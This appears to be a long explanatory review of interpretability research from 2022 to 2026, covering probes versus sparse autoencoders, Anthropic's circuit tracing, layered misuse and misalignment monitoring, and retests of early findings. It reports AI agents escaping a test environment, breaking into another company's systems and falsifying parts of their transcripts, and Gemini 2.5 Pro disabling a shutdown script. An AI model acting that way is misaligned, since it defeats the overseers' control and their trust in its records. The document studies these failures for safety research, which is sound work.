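In 2025 OpenAI considered a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, more immediately useful for monitoring than circuits, but warned that relying on it entirely would be brittle. Two developments in 2026 supported the warning. The Stack reported in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In July, AI agents running a security test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

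OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the July agents more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts, and had falsified parts of about 7% of the ones the investigators evaluated. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in either the investigators' report or OpenAI's.

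By October, OpenAI's internal monitoring system used activation probes as its first layer, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) calls layer 0. The next three layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people respond to what the system finds.

Probes suit the first position because they need little compute. *AI Safety at the Frontier* explains that a probe uses activations the model has already computed, so it adds almost nothing to the compute needed to run the model, whereas a second language model used as a monitor can double it. The order of the layers suggests that the probes screen a large volume of activity and the reviewer examines what they flag. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have worked on similar combinations to block misuse. A probe's warning still needs checking, because the probe may be responding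 to something that often accompanies bad behaviour rather than to the behaviour itself.

OpenAI's projects have shared people and tools more than they have shared a goal. Mossing co-wrote the papers on neuron descriptions, persona features and weight-sparse models. Wang and colleagues used the 2023 description method to label their features, and suggested combining such features with probes in an early-warning system. But the weight-sparse project aims to explain small models completely, while the persona studies look only for a few features that change a large model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues proposed linking the two approaches by training a sparse model to match a dense one only on an important behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's monitoring system instead starts from probes, which can flag bad behaviour without explaining how the model produced it.

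## Google DeepMind's team and the tests of sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2026

Google DeepMind also began using probes to monitor its models, but only after its interpretability team had tried more ambitious methods. The team first tried to explain circuits, then spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In early 2025 it found that simpler tools did better than SAEs on a practical task.

### Known algorithms, Chinchilla and factual recall

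In January 2023 DeepMind researchers released Tracr, a tool that translates a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Because researchers know the program, they can test whether an interpretability method recovers it. Success on these models proves little about trained ones, because Tracr gives each variable in the program its own part of the residual stream.

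Later that year the team tested whether circuit analysis would work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how the model produces the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and other standard methods worked at this scale, and the team used them to identify a small set of attention heads and MLP layers involved in the task. Some of the heads attended to the letter of the right answer. The researchers thought these heads recognized a letter by its place in the list, so that "C" meant the third item. This explanation worked fairly well for ordinary labels, but when the researchers used random letters instead, it accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour.

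In December 2023 the team published a study of how the open model Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced the recall to early MLP layers, which combine the parts of a name and add the sport, but could not explain how the neurons do this. In both studies the researchers found where the model did something but could not fully explain how.

By April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had two main goals: scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic research on them. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) reported one encouraging early result, that a single SAE feature for anger improved on an existing anger steering vector in GPT-2 XL. The team later developed JumpReLU and released Gemma Scope, but it still had no clear measure of how useful its SAEs were.

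### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the team's negative results in March 2025. They had chosen a task with an obvious use: detecting from a model's activations whether a user was asking for help with something harmful. Some prompts included jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's safety training.

The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every dimension of an activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few SAE features might rely only on relevant concepts, such as danger or violence.

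They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts given to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. A further 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used different jailbreaks and innocent instructions. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random harmful prompt than to a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. They found that:

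- An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.
- A probe on a single SAE feature could not even fit the training data.
- A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs had also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on Gemma Scope's reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

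The results were the opposite of what the team had predicted, but the task was a limited test because the linear probe was already nearly perfect, which left the SAEs almost no room to beat it. SAEs had also helped the linear probe by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the most predictive SAE features responded to question marks, and the team realized that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They then removed such differences from the data for both kinds of probe.

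Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAE probes had failed. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary might lack some of the concepts that make it up. Accidental patterns might also have their own features, so a probe limited to a few features could still rely on them. The team gave SAE research a lower priority, partly because other groups had reported similarly disappointing results.

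### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

One of those reports was a benchmark from Stanford University. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. For each concept they generated 72 training texts that contained it and 72 that did not. One of the simplest methods, difference in means, calculates

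w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

Wu and colleagues used the direction w to detect the concept, and added a multiple of w to the activations to steer the model toward the concept.

To score steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its relevance to the user's instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which punishes a low rating heavily. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. The average results were:

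| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words, without the model | 0.914 | not tested |

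The SAEs detected concepts less well than other methods mostly because of how their features were chosen. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to choose a feature for each concept, the SAEs came close to the best methods. But counting words did too, which suggests that detection was an easy test. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered even worse than the SAEs. Wu and colleagues attributed the SAEs' poor results partly to Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which tended to describe individual words instead of abstract ideas.

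Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested that explanation by labelling features differently. They looked for features that were active on Stack Exchange posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. For several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which they had found a good feature, and prompting also scored higher on their simpler labels. They showed that some SAE features steer well, but a user may not find a good one for a particular concept.

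### Probing with little or poor data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader version of the DeepMind team's test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who belonged to that team, were co-authors, so the study was not independent of it. The researchers collected 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B.

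They wanted to know whether SAEs would help someone who already had good tools. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, then recorded its score on separate test data. They repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options. With plenty of clean data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

The researchers then made the tasks harder, since SAEs might still help where an ordinary probe struggles. They used as few as two training examples, made one class as rare as 5% of the data, or mislabeled up to half of the examples. They also changed the test data for eight tasks, such as by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. On average, SAE probes gave no advantage under any of these conditions, and they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on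 the changed data.

Several promising results disappeared when the researchers improved the baselines. Kantamneni and Engels describe one example in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. At first, their probes read only the last token of a text. When they let the SAE probes use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, the share of tasks on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they compared the SAE probes with an ordinary probe that could also draw on every token.

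A reader objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse in such a comparison. A model may represent a task's concept only in a layer the researchers did not test, or the concept may combine many simpler ones, while the SAE probe can use only a limited number of features. One of the researchers replied that the results mattered little to anyone who wanted to use SAEs only to discover features. But SAEs would still be much less useful in practice if they captured the model's own concepts and not the ones people need.

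### Features with unexplained gaps

SAEs can also distort a model's concepts. One such fault is feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. It occurs when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose a model represents "mammal" as the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for "pig", so that its activation for a pig is (1, 1). A dictionary can represent this in two ways:

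- With separate features for "mammal" and "pig", both have an activation of 1, for a total of 2.
- With a single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71), that feature has an activation of 1.41.

Both reconstruct the activation, but the sparsity penalty favours the single feature because its total is lower. The "mammal" feature then stays off for pigs but is active for other mammals. In real dictionaries the gaps can look arbitrary. For example, a feature for words that start with S might be active on 95% of them and miss the rest because more specific features have absorbed them. A monitor that relied on a feature for deception could miss some kinds of deception for the same reason.

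In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used eight measures of SAE quality, including absorption. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small models. Another measure tests whether editing features can make a model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. They found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve performance on such tests.

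The Matryoshka SAE did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, although its reconstructions were slightly worse than those of other designs. It contains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activations by itself. The smallest dictionary has room only for general features such as "mammal". Because it cannot use a more specific feature from a larger dictionary to represent pigs, its "mammal" feature is less likely to develop gaps.

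*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later cast doubt on two of these measures, which remove selected features and check whether only the intended concept disappears. At one setting, both scores fell as an SAE trained, which would mean that an untrained SAE was better. Matryoshka SAEs had come first on both measures, so part of their advantage is doubtful. The most reliable measure used the 113 tasks from the probing study, but even it did not distinguish well between similar versions of one design.

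### SAEs as tools for discovery

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, thought the DeepMind team had drawn the wrong lesson from its probing results. In Marks's view, the team tested whether a classifier works better on new data when it depends on only a few concepts. That hypothesis could be false even if an SAE had split the activations perfectly. If Marks was right, the results were evidence against using interpretability for this kind of task, not against SAEs in particular.

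A member of the team replied that harmful intent was an important concept, and that a large gap between the two kinds of probe suggested the SAEs had not found it. The team had also based its decision on several failures and how hard it was to find clear successes.

Another reader proposed a fairer test, which was to check whether SAE features predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. People had defined "harmful" for the benchmark, and the model might use a slightly different concept.

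Both sides agreed that SAEs could help researchers find things they had not thought to look for. Researchers can train a probe only for a property they have already thought of. SAEs had helped show that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. They had also helped researchers find a goal that colleagues had trained a model to hide, although searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

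Marks saw another use for SAEs when researchers know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. Suppose a classifier has learned to guess people's professions from their gender because every doctor in its training data is a man. Researchers can use an SAE to find and remove the gender features even without examples of female doctors. Here too, the simple baseline of deleting gendered words from the text later did well.

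### A pragmatic approach

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team set out a new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up the goal of completely reverse engineering neural networks and would work directly on problems that might affect the safety of advanced AI. It said it had made significant tactical mistakes in 2024 by judging SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity. Those measures had improved, but nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible.

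The team now recommended choosing a "proxy task" for each project, a test on current models that shows whether the work is making progress toward a larger goal. For example, researchers preparing for future models that behave well only when they are being tested might try to suppress that behaviour in a current model. A proxy task can also test researchers' understanding of a model. The team had earlier claimed that a single direction controls whether models refuse harmful requests; if so, removing that direction should make them comply.

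The team advised starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading a model's chain of thought, and developing new ones only if those fail. It had taken this approach when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers told the model that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, so they ended the investigation. The team also noted that a steering vector made from one pair of prompts had worked at least as well as SAEs at suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

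The team gave several reasons for thinking that near-complete reverse engineering was still far off:

- Models may spread features in superposition across several layers.
- Modern models write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so explaining a single prediction covers only a small part of what they do.
- SAE reconstructions still contained substantial errors, which showed no sign of going away.
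- When researchers remove one component, others can compensate, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small.
- Models designed to be readable, such as weight-sparse transformers, cost too much to train at the scale of the most capable ones.

The team thought that networks contain some clear structure, which explains their successes so far, and many messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It was willing to leave the messy part unexplained. It argued that ambitious projects should also show their value on practical tasks, but it did not ask others to abandon them.

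### Breakthroughs or quick wins

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment that planning research around its expected impact discourages important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo also worried that the new approach would produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders instead of making AI safer. Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Nanda did not expect any single method to solve AI safety, but thought that such improvements could greatly reduce the risk.

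The team had anticipated the objection and conceded that it might be right. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research to do, but they expected researchers to do too much of it in any case, because many find it the most enjoyable kind. The team suggested exploring an idea for about two weeks and then looking for a task on which the findings made a difference. Researchers could continue after that if they deliberately chose to.

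In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argued that the two goals cannot coexist because improving a score will crowd out understanding. The team recognized part of this danger. A lie detector that responds only to phrases such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and miss real deception. The team advised researchers to keep checking whether a task still represents the larger goal and to replace it when it does not. This helps only if researchers can recognize the mismatch, which may be difficult when that goal concerns models that do not yet exist.

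The team continued to work on SAEs, and later in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the newer Gemma 3 models. In January 2026, János Kramár, Joshua Engels and other members described probes that detect attempts to use Gemini for cyberattacks. Existing probes trained on short prompts had worked poorly on very long ones, so the team developed new ways to combine a probe's scores across tokens. It also paired the probes with a language model prompted to detect the same attempts, which gave high accuracy with little compute. Google used the findings when it added misuse probes to the public versions of Gemini.

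## Circuit tracing in production language models, 2025 to 2026

While Google DeepMind's team was testing SAEs as detectors, Anthropic's interpretability team was trying to join features into circuits. In March 2025 it published attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the intermediate steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models, took to answer particular prompts. The graphs depended on a modified SAE that other researchers had explored in 2024.

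### From features to transcoders

SAE features alone did not reveal circuits, because MLP layers lie between them. To trace a feature's effects from layer 5 to layer 8, a researcher would have to follow them through thousands of nonlinear neurons.

Sam Marks and colleagues got around this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) by using gradients and interventions to estimate how much one SAE feature affects another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda objected in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that such estimates hold only for the text used to make them. For example, patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence, but not whether it always does so or whether English surnames activate the later feature too.

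They used a transcoder instead. It has the same parts as an SAE but a different target: it takes in the input x of an MLP layer and tries to return that layer's output. Training minimizes

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and the z's are its feature activations. Once transcoders stand in for the MLP layers, the direct effect of feature i on a feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is

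zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the direction that feature i writes and eⱼ is the direction that feature j reads. If dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ = (1, 0.5), the weight is their dot product, 1.0. This weight is the same for every text and only zᵢ changes, so when zᵢ is 3, feature i adds 3 to feature j's total.

The same multiplication, applied to the token embeddings, shows which tokens activate a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so Dunefsky and colleagues could tell without reading any passages that it responded to surnames, mainly Polish ones. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features, which suggests that the new training target did not make features harder to interpret. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024)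 also used transcoders to find circuits.

### Anthropic's seven steps

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this approach to every MLP layer of a model at once:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.
2. Substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers, which gives a "replacement model".
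3. Adapt the replacement model to a single prompt. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong, and freeze the attention proportions at the original model's values.
4. Calculate the linear effect of each active feature on later features and on the output, including effects that pass through the frozen attention heads.
5. Prune the graph to the features and connections that influence the answer most.
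6. Group features with similar roles into "supernodes" and label them by hand.
7. Change those features in the original model, and check whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder write to many layers because models often repeat a computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

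After step 3, the adapted model gives exactly the same output as the original because the error terms make up any difference. The match is therefore not evidence for the explanation.

For pruning, the researchers convert the effects on each feature into shares that add up to one, ignoring their signs. They then multiply the shares along every path. If "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.4 of the input to "Austin", that path contributes 0.2. A direct link of 0.1 would bring the total influence of "Dallas" to 0.3. With A as the table of all shares, the sum over paths of every length is

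B = A + A² + A³ + …

Pruning a graph typically removes about nine-tenths of its nodes and reduces the behaviour it explains by a fifth. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. Their introductory example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorized the association.

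The graph contained both a route through Texas and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which raised the score of "Austin" both directly and through features that promote that word. The word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals in general, which also supported "Austin".

The researchers chose their feature labels and groups before testing them. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features that promote capitals, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features that promote capitals, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

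The researchers then ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not produce this answer, so a later part of the model must use the state to find the capital. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention. The swaps do not show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut.

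### Rhymes, sums and invented working

The same paper gave evidence that Haiku plans rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated features for an arbitrary word at the line break, and Haiku ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined.

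For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. One combined the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a final digit of 5. The other estimated the sum as near 92. Together they gave 95. Suppressing the features for a final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. But suppressing those for a final 9 made it answer 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one.

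The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in some academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers, added to 1959, gave the year of publication, which was therefore 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Other researchers had found evidence that language models store numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, much like the small network that learned modular addition. Anthropic's graphs instead showed a lookup table for addition. Transcoders are trained to reproduce outputs with few active features, not to preserve geometry, so they may split one smooth structure into many separate entries.

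One graph contradicted the model's written reasoning. Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated that value. The graph traced 0.8 to the user's 4 and the 5 in the problem, and Haiku changed its working when researchers changed the suggested answer. The graph did not show why Haiku used the suggestion, because that depended on attention.

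### How much the graphs miss

The replacement model often behaves differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Their largest replacement model, with 10 million features, chose the same next token as the original about half the time. The transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the one trained on the research model.

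The researchers also altered features in both the original model and the version adapted to one prompt. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew substantially over further layers, so long chains of steps in a graph are less reliable than short ones. The intervention tests were also fairly lenient, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

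Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

Researchers can trace what an error term affects but not what caused it. When a user asked for malware using scrambled spelling, Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

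Graphs also include only active features by default, although an inactive one can be important. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are on unless features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features are off. They found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin".

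The method's largest gap was that it did not explain attention. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph showed that "Sally" had appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to it. Anthropic's 2021 study of induction heads had explained this step in small models, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that their method could be seen as a regression in this respect.

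### Explaining where a model attends

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap. The team rewrote the 2021 formula for a head's score in terms of features. Suppose the query token's vector is a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … and the key token's is b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + …, where the a's and b's are feature activations and the u's and v's are their directions. Apart from terms for biases and errors, the score is then

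the sum over all i and j of aᵢbⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K vⱼ)

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort the terms by size and examine the largest.

The team also needed to know which attention heads carried each connection, but the number of possible chains of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore switched to SAEs on the residual stream of every layer, so that each connection crossed only one layer. In doing so, they gave up the linear steps through MLP layers that had been the reason for using transcoders.

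In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads matched on features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers stopped these heads from matching on the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", Haiku predicted generic names for an aunt instead. They had to do this in 3% to 10% of all heads, possibly because other heads compensated.

When Haiku was asked questions such as whether a banana is yellow, some of its attention heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour was right, and others did so when it was wrong. Haiku did not seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads also helped to check sums.

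The method explains a head's score for each token separately, but attention depends on how the scores compare. The team could not yet automatically find the features that kept a head from attending to other tokens. In university research on the same problem, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components.

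### Open tools and replications

In May 2025, Anthropic released a free circuit-tracing library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski had built as part of the company's fellowship program. Anyone could also make attribution graphs on the Neuronpedia website. That August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint report on what they had found since March. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) counted more than 7,000 graphs made on the site.

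The replications reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model than Haiku, also had an intermediate "Texas" step and a shortcut. Goodfire revisited GPT-2 and the task of completing a war's dates with a later year. It found some features that promoted larger numbers, but also one that promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested the two-step pattern more widely. They wrote 100 prompts about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country, and used GPT-5 mini to group the features in Gemma 2 2B's graphs. The groups included one for the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 prompts. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activation raised it. This is much better evidence that the pattern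 is common than the single Dallas example, though only for simple questions about capitals.

Their method also reduced the work of labeling a graph, which can take a researcher one or two hours. GPT-5 mini did it for 5 to 60 cents. However, its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show the known structure. Patel and colleagues also ran the method on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Another model picked out 10 of the graphs for them to read, and they found two interesting.

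The method remained in use in 2026, mainly for research. *CLT-Forge* (2026) introduced another library for training cross-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoder circuits to study planning in models of different sizes, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) used Anthropic's library to trace the features behind a probe's output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapted the method to models that process both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) found that as an image generator forms a picture, influence shifts from the part of the model that handles text to the part that handles the image.

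### From single prompts to whole models

Circuit tracing revived the original circuits method and applied it to a commercial language model. Researchers again interpreted features and the connections between them, then tested their explanations by editing the model. However, an attribution graph explains only one prediction on one prompt, whereas the curve circuits of 2021 described weights that apply to every photograph. For example, a graph can show how Haiku adds 36 and 59, but it does not directly show how Haiku adds numbers in general.

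Ameisen and colleagues also tried to interpret the transcoder weights that apply to every text, but most were hard to interpret. Because millions of features share the residual stream, two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. The researchers reduced this interference by giving more importance to pairs that are often active together, but this also hides cases where one feature keeps another inactive. They succeeded mainly with addition, where they could restrict the analysis to features active on 10,000 sums. They described the goal of circuit research as a complete set of readable features and connections, valid on all inputs, and acknowledged that their graphs fell short of it.

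Even explanations of single prompts required a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,800 hours for Gemma 2 9B. Lindsey and colleagues called the method a "stepping stone" and thought they would quite likely replace it.

Ordinary MLP neurons may be able to replace transcoders in circuit tracing. Anthropic's tests had favoured transcoders, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. On the capitals task, they identified small sets of neurons that link a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons.

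## Early landmark results tested again

Between 2020 and 2026, researchers retested six of the field's early findings. They used new prompts and larger models, trained many more networks, and in one case tested a method on people.

### Pictures of what neurons detect

In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert presented feature visualizations, synthetic images that strongly activate a neuron, to show what the neuron detects. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such images help people predict what a network will do. Participants saw synthetic images for one of InceptionV1's detectors, then chose which of two photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they instead saw photographs that activated the detector,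 they were right 92% of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average.

The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. Their first experiment had 10 participants, and a second with 23 gave the same result. Participants who knew the technique did no better than the others. The test was also fairly easy, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the detector's range. The synthetic images would probably help less with ordinary photographs from the middle of that range.

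Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualization can have nothing to do with a neuron's normal role. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that computes

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

Here F is a unit that responds to feathers and D is one that responds to doughnuts. E is a classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and k is a large number. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, the second term is zero and A equals D. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

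The researchers then looked for a similar problem in an unaltered InceptionV1. If the synthetic image for "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same neurons as photographs of cats do. In the first two-thirds of the layers, however, the activations for a class's synthetic images were about as different from those for its photographs as the activations for photographs of different classes were from each other. The similarity rose only in later layers. The researchers tested only visualizations of output units, so the result does not directly discredit visualizations of neurons in earlier layers, such as the curve detectors.

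Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least is not enough to predict its activation on other inputs, unless one already knows a lot about the unit. They still recommend visualizations for exploring a network, but not for confirming an explanation. Olah's group had warned that visualization would never be enough by itself, and had used it as only one of seven tests of the curve detectors. The criticism therefore applies less to that work than to claims about neurons based only on visualizations.

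### The circuit for finding a name

Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that a circuit of 26 attention heads kept 87% of GPT-2 small's performance at completing a sentence with the right name. They already knew that removing heads could mislead, because backup heads took over when they removed the main ones. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the 87% also depended on how one switches off the rest of the model:

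- Blocking individual connections instead of whole heads raised the median score to well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.
- Replacing an output with one from a single unrelated sentence, instead of an average over many, lowered the score.
- Making the replacements at every token, instead of only where the circuit's description called for them, also lowered it.

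The circuit's score even depended on whether the results were averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points in one sentence and 1 in another, and the circuit does so by 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real data. The circuit matched the model well on average but not on many individual sentences.

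Some of these choices change the task the circuit has to perform. Replacing outputs with zeros also removes the signal that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever produces that signal. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves the signal, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Miller and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot identify the best circuit for a task without specifying how they will test it.

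Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed the sentences instead. According to the original explanation, the model rules out the repeated name and gives the one that remains. This should fail if both names are repeated, for example if a story introduces John and Mary together, then mentions that Mary was happy, and ends with "John gave a drink to". The researchers measured how strongly the model and the circuit preferred the right name, as a difference in logits:

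| Sentences | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
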